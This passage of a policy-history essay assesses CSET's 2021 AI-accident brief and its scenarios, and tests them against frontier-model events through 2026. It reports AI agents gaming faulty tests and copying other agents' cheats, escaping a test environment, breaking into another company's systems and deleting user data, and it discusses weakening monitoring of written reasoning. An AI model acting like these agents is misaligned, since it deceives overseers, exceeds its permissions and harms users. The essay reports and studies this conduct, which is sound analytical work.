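After the first blackout, the utility installs a version of the software that discards obviously wrong data. That fixes the robustness problem, but the software's objective still leaves out wear on the turbines, so it causes another blackout a year later even though the data is good.

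Ten of the twelve stories have a named source, but several of the sources do not involve machine learning. The false alert in Hawaii was a human mistake, and the 737 MAX used conventional software. These cases are good evidence that people and automated systems fail together in surprising ways, but weaker evidence that machine learning makes such failures more common. That claim rests mainly on the laboratory research described earlier.

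*How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, Tadjdeh's column for the defence magazine National Defense, opens with the missile story. In the story, US Strategic Command has a new system called Global Eye, which scans gigabytes of data every second and can launch an interceptor on its own if it detects a missile with high certainty. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait create a glare on the horizon, which Global Eye misclassifies as a series of missile launches, and it fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects them as they reach the stratosphere, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

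In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Five years later, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew believed that the airliner was a fighter descending to attack, although the ship's own system showed it climbing. The 1983 case supports keeping a person in charge of such decisions, but the Vincennes case makes that argument less clear, because the crew would have done better to read their system more carefully.

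The US Army's Patriot air defence system is probably a closer match for Global Eye. In 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. CNAS (2026) cites the Patriot as an example of the danger of losing control of even simple automated systems.

In the factory story, ChipCorp buys software called Optimizr to run its computer chip plant. Managers give it goals instead of detailed commands, and it runs thousands of simulations a minute to find the best way of reaching them. Soon after it goes live, it sends strange instructions to the plant's six lithography machines, worth more than $100 million each. The instructions trigger an unknown mechanical flaw, the machines overheat and melt, and ChipCorp goes bankrupt. Investigators find that somebody had told Optimizr to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line that quarter. With no chips to package, the line would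 not run and so could not have an unplanned outage.

This accident is an example of reward hacking, and it has two sources. One is a funny example from research. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy described a program that learned to play old Nintendo games and, when it was about to lose at Tetris, paused the game and left it paused. The other is an attack on a German steel mill, which shows that commands sent over a network can wreck heavy machinery, although hackers sent the commands in that case.

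The factory story is less convincing than the missile story. Optimizr plans by running simulations based on the plant's schematics, so it could find the flaw only if it could be inferred from them, even though no engineer had noticed it. That is possible, but the simulation would have to be detailed enough to predict how an expensive machine would melt. A real system would more likely cheat in a less dramatic way, perhaps by slowing production until the packaging line hardly ran. An official who dismissed the melted machines as far-fetched could miss this kind of failure, which would cost money for months before anyone understood why.

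### Five things that make accidents more likely

Arnold and Toner's first risk factor is competitive pressure, which leads companies and armies to skimp on testing and training. Their example is again the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed and tested in a hurry to keep up with a similar Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The second is complexity, for which they draw on the sociologist Perrow, who argued that some accidents become practically inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can fully follow.

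The third factor is speed. Scharre had compared war with stock markets, where trading algorithms can cause a crash within minutes. As CNAS (2018) summarised his argument, regulators installed circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but battlefields have no equivalent. The fourth factor is untrained or distracted users. Arnold and Toner warned that a simple question-and-answer interface can make a complicated, error-prone tool seem easy to use safely.

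The last is the use of one model in many places. Imagine 1,000 self-driving cars, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing on any given day. If they fail independently, the fleet will average one crash a day, and a day with more than ten crashes is about a one-in-100-million event. Now suppose all the cars share a flaw, and on one day in 1,000 something triggers it in every car. All 1,000 cars crash that day, and none crash on the other 999. The average is still one crash a day, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference between the two fleets.

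The taxi story shows how companies can create this kind of risk while trying to improve safety. The engineers test their face detector by stepping in front of the cars, which brake as they should. The company then sends the update to every taxi at once, though nobody has tested it next to a bus with a singer's face on the side.

### The four requests

Arnold and Toner called their proposals "initial" and addressed them to the federal government. They first asked for a shared collection of reports on AI accidents and near misses. One model was the aviation database of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Another was the centres through which companies and government exchange information about cyberattacks. To persuade companies to contribute, the government could keep commercially sensitive details confidential or set a common format for reports.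 It could also make some kinds of reports compulsory, as Congress was then considering for cyberattacks.

The second request was money for safety research. Arnold and Toner wrote that government and industry were spending billions of dollars a year on AI, but almost none of it on safety. They pointed out that federal research funding had helped other safety and security technologies, such as cryptography and airbag sensors. The 2021 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law, had already called on two federal agencies to invest in "trustworthy AI", but Arnold and Toner weren't sure how much money would follow.

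Third, they wanted standards and a way to test systems against them. They wrote that there was no commonly accepted definition of safe AI and no standard test of a system's accident risk. They said Congress should therefore pay NIST to build a National AI Testbed, an online collection of datasets, code and simulated environments in which anyone could try to make a system fail. Arnold and Toner cited CSET's own 2019 comments to NIST in support of this request.

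*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that AI needs new definitions of safety. It argues that safety-critical and defence systems already have to meet established risk thresholds, and that AI developers have replaced proven methods with vaguer ones that make their products easier to deploy. The paper is about the military use of large general-purpose models, which came later than the brief, but its warning applies to any new standard. Officials should ask whether the new standard would be stricter or looser than the rules that already cover the aircraft, weapon or power plant in question.

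Finally, Arnold and Toner recommended working with other countries through research alliances and bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the OECD. They suggested that governments might even engage with China on accident prevention, because China faced the same risks.

These requests would have given the government more information and expertise, but no new power to stop an unsafe system from being deployed. Only the option of compulsory reporting would have forced companies to do anything. None of the requests directly addresses competitive pressure, which comes first among the risk factors, although a standard that bound every competitor might have helped.

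The recommendations also fit some of the twelve stories better than others. The taxi company might have learned about the Chinese bus from a shared database. A national testbed probably wouldn't have included a model of ChipCorp's lithography machines, so it would have been less useful in that case. Military secrecy would probably keep the tests and near misses of a missile defence system like Global Eye out of any public collection. Officials needed other measures for weapons, which defence analysts had been working on.

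### The military version of the argument

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig expected the pursuit of military superiority to make accidents more likely, because new military technology spreads quickly, often to countries with lower standards and less money for safety. Accidents in those countries could also harm the United States.

Danzig had little faith in keeping "humans in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what a machine does. According to Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), he thought decisions would probably reach the operator too late, so designers had to build in safeguards from the beginning. This conflicts with Lohn's advice to use human oversight as a backup. Danzig wanted the military to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, to build systems that could recover from failure, and to agree with opponents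 on reporting systems and shared controls.

*Building Trust through Testing* (2020) was more practical. CSET hosted the report on its website, but it came from WestExec Advisors, a consultancy. Its managing partner, former under secretary of defense Michèle Flournoy, wrote the report with Avril Haines, soon to be director of national intelligence, and Gabrielle Chefitz. According to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, they found that the Pentagon's well-established system for testing weapons was poorly suited to AI. They wanted an office to coordinate AI testing, a framework that matched the amount of testing to the risk, and more research. Flournoy also called for "red-teaming", in which testers play the enemy and try to make the system fail. ITEA's *T&E for Cybersecurity and Readiness* (2020) counted 11 recommendations.

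Later research supports their focus on what happens before a weapon reaches its users. *Machine Failing* (2024) examined military accidents involving software and found that choices by procurement officials and contractors had made the operators likely to fail. The operators made mistakes too, but better training alone would not have removed the cause.

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety, a problem that one country's testing office cannot solve. They thought talk of an AI arms race was exaggerated, since military spending on AI was still modest. But if each country fears that its rivals will deploy first, each has a reason to cut testing short, and all may end up with weapons they can't rely on. Armies might accept this risk more readily than companies because accidents are already routine in military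 training. Early-warning systems are also hard to train, because nuclear attacks are so rare that developers have hardly any real data.

They considered confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of an accidental war. Their main model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating close to each other. A similar agreement for autonomous vehicles might set rules for their behaviour, require countries to share information about deployments in disputed areas and provide a hotline for emergencies. One possible rule was that an autonomous ship never fires first. Other countries could check at least some of the rules by watching what the vehicles do, without access to their software.

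Horowitz and Scharre offered their ideas for discussion without endorsing any particular one, and they acknowledged the drawbacks. If countries shared their testing methods, an enemy's weapons might become more effective as well as safer. Rules may also collapse in wartime, as happened in the First World War, when submarines couldn't follow the old law on stopping merchant ships without exposing themselves to attack. The United States and China already had agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued.

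One of these ideas was an agreement that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons. At a CNAS event in March 2021, Toner called a public American commitment to this a "no brainer" (*Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, CNAS, 2021). Danzig's doubts about human control were mostly about fast operations, in which a person can do little more than approve the machine's decision. A government can choose to make a nuclear launch slower than that, so his doubts don't necessarily count against the agreement. The harder problem is that a state afraid of losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want an automatic response. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that the less a country trusts its ability to strike back, the more likely it is to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces.

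The agreement among these authors is less independent than it looks. Open Philanthropy had based part of its case for CSET on *Technology Roulette*, a report it had funded with a 2017 grant, according to its own records. It later gave CNAS another $400,352 so that Danzig could take the message to officials and to security leaders abroad. It also supported the WestExec report through a separate $540,000 contract, and Danzig led the discussion when CSET presented that report. The shared funding doesn't make the arguments wrong, but a congressional aide who heard the same warning from CSET, WestExec and Danzig would have heard it from people with the same funder. The Carnegie Corporation separately funded Horowitz and Scharre's report.

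### Learning from aircraft

Aviation was the most popular example of how to do better. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Gupta, 2020) summarised Will Hunt's study for the Berkeley centre, which drew on interviews with people in the industry. Hunt found little sign that competition was pushing airlines or manufacturers to adopt unsafe AI. They used AI to plan routes and predict when parts would need maintenance, but didn't let it fly the plane, a pattern he called a gentle race to the top.

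One reason is that passengers who lose confidence in one company may stop trusting the whole industry. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Certification is also slow and expensive, which discourages companies from rushing. Hunt recommended that regulators in different countries work out common standards and encourage companies to share information about failures.

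Hunt drew a different lesson from the 737 MAX than Arnold and Toner did. For Hunt, the fines, lost contracts and damaged reputation that followed the crashes showed why aviation companies have strong reasons to be careful. Arnold and Toner saw a company that had been careless because it feared losing business. Their reading is more worrying for AI, because if the threat of punishment wasn't enough in an industry with strict certification and expert investigators, it will probably be even less effective where neither exists.

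*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) described how the AI Incident Database began. Several people had been keeping their own lists of AI failures in online documents, but the lists were incomplete and hard to search. With the Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and non-profits, McGregor combined such material into a public database of more than 1,000 press and academic reports. Each incident got a number and could have many reports. The 737 MAX crashes, for instance, were incident 3, with 18 reports.

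McGregor wanted people to search the database before they released a product. A social network about to add automatic translation could look up "translate" and find that police had arrested a man after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". An engineer working on a self-driving car could read about incident 36, the face on the Chinese bus. The database offered no official analysis, partly because the Partnership's members disagreed too much to produce one, but outside groups could add their own classifications.

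In their CSET brief, Arnold and Toner thanked McGregor for his feedback and cited nine of the database's entries, including incident 36 as a source for their taxi story. They still asked the government for a repository because a collection of news stories can include only what journalists find out. A company that catches a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt has no reason to tell a newspaper, but it might tell a government agency that promised to keep the company's name out of the report.

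### How far the comparison holds

In aviation, an accident involves serious damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that makes an accident much more likely. A cockpit fire that goes out before it hurts anyone is an incident, and investigators can learn from it without waiting for a disaster. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) explains that aviation workers can also report problems anonymously and without fear of punishment. It puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than one in 98 million. McGregor credits shared records with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, though better equipment and training also contributed.

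AI developers could benefit from pooling reports for the same reason. Suppose a fault appears once in every million uses, and 20 companies each use the system 100,000 times a year. A single company would see the fault once every ten years on average, while all 20 together would see it about twice a year.

Nuclear weapons are a less useful comparison, even though Danzig took his model of careful safeguards from them. He conceded that they were easier to control than AI. Few countries have them, and making them requires rare materials that inspectors can track. Horowitz doubted that formal arms control would work for a technology with so many uses, saying at the March 2021 event that "it's not like we had arms control for electricity". Nuclear power stations are closer to Arnold and Toner's civilian accidents, but there are only a few hundred in the world, and regulators know who operates each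 one.

The comparison with aircraft has problems. Investigators know roughly what a flight should look like, whereas people can use AI for almost anything. Aviation authorities also know how many flights take off and how far they go, so they can calculate an accident rate. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) drew on all 874 incidents that the database held on 13 January 2025, but the total can't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because it would also rise if more people used AI or more journalists wrote about it.

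Some harms don't look like incidents. In the skin cancer story, no patient knows that the app has failed. Public health researchers discover the problem years later, from a rise in late-stage diagnoses. The wrong answers come one at a time and look like ordinary missed cancers, so a reporting system built for crashes could easily overlook them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 entries and concluded that some kinds of AI incident are hard to define as single events, and that some uncertainty about them is unavoidable.

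Copying creates a different problem, because every copy of a program has the same faults. Every 737 MAX had the same flight control program, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the planes around the world, which they could do because they knew who owned each plane and all the planes did the same job. A general-purpose model may be part of hundreds of products whose makers have never heard of one another. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can shut the model down, but a hospital and a bank might both lose a service because of a fault that affected only a translation app. If people have downloaded the model, nobody can recall every copy.

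McGregor partly anticipated this. Besides the aviation database, he borrowed from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number that people in any industry can use. By 2020 it listed 141,076 flaws. But McGregor's database assigns numbers to events rather than to the flaws that cause them. If a single fault in a widely used model caused a bad diagnosis, a wrongful arrest and a car crash, the database would probably record three unrelated incidents, and a bank using the same model would have no reason to read any of them. To warn the bank, somebody would have to find out which model was behind each incident, and news reports often don't include that information.

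## How well did their warnings fit frontier models?

In 2023, governments were worried that language models might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and that developers might be unable to control future models. Four of the warnings in Arnold and Toner's 2021 CSET brief on AI accidents bear on those fears: reward hacking, competitive pressure, the risk that one fault may affect every copy of a widely used model, and a remark that a system might resist control. Developers now run language models as agents that write files, run programs and use websites with little supervision. By 2026 these agents had misbehaved often enough to test the warnings.

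### Reward hacking after 2021

Arnold and Toner hoped that developers would catch most reward hacking in testing, before it did any damage. Five years later, testing itself caused some of the damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic later reported that its own models had escaped from a test environment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the companies blamed much of this on small operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access, and on very difficult or impossible tasks that drove the agents to "cheat". The first alignment lesson in OpenAI's technical report on the break-in is headed "Reward hacking is a common problem in training and evaluations".

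The break-in was not an isolated case. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its permissions and deceived somebody. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 24 cases it took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. The catalogue is good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but a poor guide to which company's models behave worst, since a company that publishes nothing would hardly appear in it.

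Arnold and Toner's explanation fits current models less well than their warning does. They wrote that a human employee could have worked out that boosting engagement did not justify promoting illegal content, whereas a machine learning system could only follow the rules it had. That was true of the program steering the boat in CoastRunners, because nobody had given the program a definition of a race. Current language models can explain what a rule written in plain English means, but they sometimes break it anyway.

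Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how often this happens. Agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty and would fail correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so. They had been given the rule, so a clearer statement of the objective would probably not have been enough to prevent this. Rudner and Toner's brief on specification fits this case better than the accident brief because it separates what the designer wrote down from what the system does.

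The idea behind the altered photographs in CSET's brief on robustness also applies to language models, although the photographs may look like the most dated part of the series. Developers train language models partly by having a second model, which has learned from human ratings, score their answers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that this training favours any answer the second model wrongly scores highly. This resembles the attack on the picture of Healy Hall, except that nobody intends it.

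The same essay, from the research group FAR.AI, describes a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go player, in 97% of games after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The essay gives only a 20% chance that researchers will solve this weakness before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. CSET's lesson for officials, that a high average score can hide severe failures, still held for much more capable systems.

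### When copies influence each other

Arnold and Toner compared a widely used model to Microsoft Windows, which attracts hackers because a single flaw exposes so many computers. An accident close to the kind they had in mind seems to have happened in July 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that the model deleted files and entire databases of users in many parts of the world without their consent. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so the details need checking.

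Their example, a fleet of self-driving cars with the same flaw, assumes that the cars do not affect one another. But agents often work in teams and read each other's work, and Vaid found that one agent's misconduct can lead others to copy it. In some experiments, teams of 4 or 16 agents shared a record of earlier submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

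Testing agents one at a time can understate the risk of cheating in a team. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating and they decide independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If an automatic check accepts the cheating and the other agents see this, most of them may cheat too. An inspector who tested the agents individually would have reported a 7% failure rate and might have approved the model.

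Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share was only 12% after three rounds.

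These results come from a narrow setting. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore doesn't always spread, but a regulator who relies on testing single agents could miss it when it does.

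### Competition and control

The evidence on competitive pressure is harder to interpret. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic assured a Senate subcommittee that they were committed to keeping AI under human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of "significant efforts" to build safety into the company's systems "at all levels". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted these assurances with the companies' later conduct, reporting that both had risen to the top of the industry by aggressively upgrading their chatbots. Arnold and Toner would have expected such a race to produce accidents, but haste is only one possible cause of the operational mistakes behind the 2026 break-ins.

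In a single sentence near the end of the section on assurance, Arnold and Toner wrote that a system "might even actively resist being controlled", either by design or because it had learned to do so in training. They illustrated this with the autopilot that dampens its pilots' corrections, which it was designed to do. Learned resistance is much closer to what worried people in 2023, but Arnold and Toner gave it no story, source or recommendation of its own.

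Events since then support a weaker version of the remark. Agents have evaded restrictions and misled people, usually while trying to finish a task. Much of this looks like reward hacking by systems with access to more tools, and it is different from fighting to avoid being switched off. Still, an official who remembered the remark would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who had thought of loss of control only as science fiction.

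Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, so people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble. CSET's brief on interpretability did not discuss this way of monitoring systems. It may not last, as Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its Astra model could reveal about misbehaviour. The CSET series' general warning that people may be unable to tell why a system acts as it does remains sound, even though the tools have changed.

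One security lesson OpenAI drew from the Hugging Face break-in was that a company's controls should be independent of one another. Lohn gave very similar advice in 2020, recommending backups that don't all fail in the same way. OpenAI didn't necessarily get the idea from CSET, since engineers in many fields have worked this way for decades.

### What the accident brief left out

None of the twelve scenarios involves a language model. OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, announced the year before, appears only in an endnote supporting a passing mention of fiction written by computers. Arnold and Toner warn about simple question-and-answer interfaces in terms that now read like a description of ChatGPT, but their source is a magazine article about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

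A deeper difference is that most of Arnold and Toner's accidents come from AI's fragility, while many of the fears of 2023 were about models that work well. They described AI as "powerful in many ways, but profoundly fragile in others", and in their accidents a camera misreads a face or a controller relies on a broken sensor. A chatbot that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for growing a pathogen has not malfunctioned, and a reliability test might even count the answer as a success. To find this kind of danger, a tester has to ask what the model can do, as well as how often it fails at its intended job. The brief proposed no such tests, partly because Arnold and Toner had set misuse aside.

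They also expected harm to come after release. Their National AI Testbed was supposed to expose a system's faults before anyone relied on it, which makes sense if a system can do no harm during testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before any customer had used them for that task, and a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the break-in. After another incident, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a coding forum, the company acknowledged there was still no "clear standard" for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation and deployment. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* has the full statement.

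Arnold and Toner never mention human extinction. The worst disaster in their brief is the missile story, in which the AI system's only role is to make a mistake that might lead to nuclear war. The Berkeley guidance of June 2022 did cover catastrophic risks and general-purpose AI, but it was meant for NIST and companies, so an ordinary congressional aide was less likely to read it.

### CSET's work on GPT-3 and computing power

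CSET had studied language models, but in other reports. In May 2021, two months before the accident brief, CSET published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which asked whether GPT-3 could write disinformation. OpenAI had given the researchers free access to the model, which was not yet open to the public. They tried it on six tasks that are common in disinformation campaigns:

| Task | What GPT-3 could do |
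|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme | Excelled, with little human help |
| Turn a headline into a medium-length story | Did well, and more consistently after extra training |
| Rewrite a news article with a new slant | Did reasonably well, in a small study |
| Invent the beginnings of a conspiracy theory | Easily imitated the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement |
| Target particular religious or racial groups | Produced credible messages within minutes when working with a person, often using stereotypes and racist language |
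| Change people's opinions | Moved survey respondents on two foreign policy questions when a person selected the messages |

In the last of these tests, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 would not replace the people who run such campaigns, but could help them write far more. Ben Buchanan, a co-author, made the same point in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). That September, Breaking Defense (2021) repeated the report's description of the model as "autocomplete on steroids" to its defence readers.

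Of all CSET's work before ChatGPT, this report came closest to how governments would later want to examine frontier models. The researchers chose one general-purpose model and one harmful use, then measured how well the model performed. They treated the result as a "low-end estimate" because a foreign government would have more money and fewer scruples. Anyone testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities has to make a similar allowance.

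Their remedies were further from the later debate. Because GPT-3's writing was so hard to distinguish from a person's, they advised concentrating on the infrastructure that spreads disinformation, such as fake accounts. This was sensible advice about propaganda, but it gave the company that built the model little to do. It would also be useless against a model that helps someone develop a weapon, since that help doesn't have to reach an audience. In January 2023, researchers from CSET, OpenAI and elsewhere returned to the subject in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. By then they were warning that the new abilities of such models are hard to anticipate.

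Lohn and Musser wrote in *AI and Compute* (2022) that, with enough computing power, developers could build models with many abilities that nobody had deliberately taught them. GPT-3 had already picked up two, writing passable computer code and composing simple music. Lohn and Musser also expected other developers to build products on top of a few very large models. An official who read the paper in January 2022 would have understood two of the main features of a frontier model.

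The same official would have expected AI progress to rely less on growth in computing power. Between 2012 and 2018, the computing power used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that if this continued and computing got no cheaper, training a single model would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. They therefore expected the growth to slow within two or three years, if it had not already. Chip shortages and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors were further reasons to expect a slowdown. They thought future progress would depend more on better algorithms and on systems built for particular uses.

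The brief's arithmetic was right, since training costs cannot outgrow the economy, but its starting rate was probably too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that the computing power used in training had doubled about every six months, not every 3.4 months. At the slower rate, a thousandfold increase would take about five years instead of less than three. Epoch AI agreed that training compute could not keep growing so much faster than chips improved for many years, but the slower rate left more time before training became unaffordable. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, fourteen months after the brief, and CNAS later projected training runs far larger than GPT-4's even after allowing for costs and hardware limits.

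Lohn and Musser expected a slowdown, and this affected their advice. They recommended training and recruiting more researchers, and wanted the owners of the largest models to give vetted outsiders access, so that a few rich organisations didn't control the field. They acknowledged that some models might be too dangerous to share freely, but proposed no safety requirements for the companies that trained them. CSET kept to a similar view afterwards, saying in its announcement of a later talk by Musser that computing power "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were".

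Before ChatGPT, nobody at CSET combined these two reports with the accident brief's warnings in a single explainer about what might go wrong with a very capable language model.

### What the map of research left at the edge

CSET's own survey of safety research helps to show how the centre saw the subject. Toner and Acharya estimated that safety might make up less than 1% of all AI research. They used a database that groups papers by how they cite one another, and found 42 groups of AI papers in which at least 5% of the papers contained a term taken from overviews of AI safety. They cut the list to 13 after looking at the titles, then read samples of the papers and dropped any group in which fewer than 40% seemed relevant. They based their estimate on the eight groups that remained, which contained 15,197 papers.

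The largest of the eight groups, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of that topic had drawn attention away from related problems. A group on language processing was among those they dropped, because they judged only about 16% of its 548 papers relevant. These estimates were rough. For one group on learning from human feedback and demonstrations, the relevant share is 81% in the main text but 56% in the appendix.

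Toner and Acharya put another group of 1,268 papers and books, on AI risks and futures, in an appendix. They left it out of the main analysis because most of it wasn't technical research on a particular kind of safety. The group included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people. Its second most cited work was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper behind much of the vocabulary that CSET was teaching. Researchers who cited that paper often cited Bostrom too, so the border between practical safety work and speculation about the future was less clear than the brief's layout suggests.

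Toner and Acharya looked for research on the more extreme concerns, so the omission was not due to ignorance. Their search terms included "superintelligence", "AI alignment" and "corrigibility", which refers to whether people can correct a system without the system interfering.

### Why the accounts stayed narrow

One explanation is that most people at CSET sincerely thought very powerful AI was far off. Toner's remark that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled" supports this. So does Lohn and Musser's forecast, since someone who expected the largest models to run short of computing power had little reason to plan for their successors. But this explanation fits Toner poorly. She told Schneider in their interview that she came from the AI safety community and that it took such possibilities seriously. Yet she co-wrote the accident brief, several of the *Key Concepts* briefs and the map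 of research.

Concern for credibility could explain that. A new centre that wanted national security officials to trust it might have lost their trust by opening with human extinction. Arnold and Toner kept to technology that already existed or soon would, and Toner and Acharya noted that many AI researchers were sceptical of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the most cited work in their appendix. CSET's main funder had also worried that drawing attention to the subject too early might do harm. This is all consistent with deliberate caution but doesn't prove it, because an author who simply thought that examples close to everyday life were clearer would have made the same choices.

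Toner's own explanation was that CSET relied on evidence. By 2025, she said, the gap between existing systems and the feared future ones had narrowed so much in two years that researchers could gather evidence by studying current systems and extrapolating from them. The centre was hiring someone to work on frontier AI.

A later survey shows how much a preference for established evidence can narrow the range of risks considered. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was what the survey called undesirable behaviour, which included systems that resist correction or change their own code. Whatever its staff believed, a think tank that followed the published research would have written a great deal about noisy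 or unusual data and very little about undesirable behaviour.

Method is the best supported of the three explanations, because a participant gave it and the texts bear it out. But Toner was looking back from 2025, when it was clear how fast the field had moved. Method also doesn't explain why the accident brief left out language models, since CSET had published its tests of GPT-3 only weeks earlier. A simpler explanation may be that CSET's cybersecurity project had studied GPT-3 as a tool for propagandists, while Arnold and Toner were writing about accidents. By dividing the subject into misuse and accidents, CSET may have made it harder to see that the same model could pose both kinds of problem.

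### The opposite criticism

Other critics thought that technical accounts of AI safety paid too little attention to the present. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the 2016 paper's categories with real accidents. Their criticism is older than its date suggests, because they cite nothing published after 2020. Most of their argument also applies to CSET's scheme, which descended from the research they criticized, though they were not writing about CSET.

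Their main examples were fatal car crashes. In the Uber case, the driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment, but relied too much on the system and did not react. In both cases, a safeguard existed but failed because of the way people used it, and a researcher who looked only at the vision software would have missed that.

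Raji and Dobbe also questioned the focus on unintended harm, since a company may know about a harm and accept it because someone else will suffer it. They mention Netflix, which was sued for exposing customers' private records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and the poorly paid workers who label disturbing images for training data. An official who had learned to look for design errors might not think to ask who profited from the system or whether the people it affected had any say.

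Some of this criticism does not apply to the explainers, which discussed present harms, operators who trust systems too much, and competitive pressure. Arnold and Toner also cited poor interfaces as a cause of ship collisions. Where CSET left out operator training, it still called the subject "worthy of substantial attention". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that most of the technical research they reviewed dealt with practical problems in current systems, so it is wrong to assume that technical safety work ignores them.

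The reply is only partly convincing. An author may reasonably leave a subject out, but CSET never published a series on operators, managers and affected communities to match its series on technical safety. Toner and Acharya defined AI safety as primarily technical research, rather than legal, political or social research. If Congress had followed Arnold and Toner's advice to spend more on AI safety and used that definition, most of the money would have gone to computer scientists. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a similar complaint about a much later document, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

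One criticism of CSET concerns more capable future systems and the other concerns present institutions, but the two are compatible. The 2026 break-ins involved both agents far more capable than anything in the twelve scenarios and people who had given them internet access by mistake.

Vaid's experiments also show that workplace rules matter even when all the workers are AI agents. In the first round of one experiment, a third of the agents in teams cheated before seeing any other agent cheat. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it. An investigator who examined the model but not its instructions would have missed the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore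 recommends that developers keep the information investigators would need, such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and provide it on request.

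## What did governments take up before ChatGPT?

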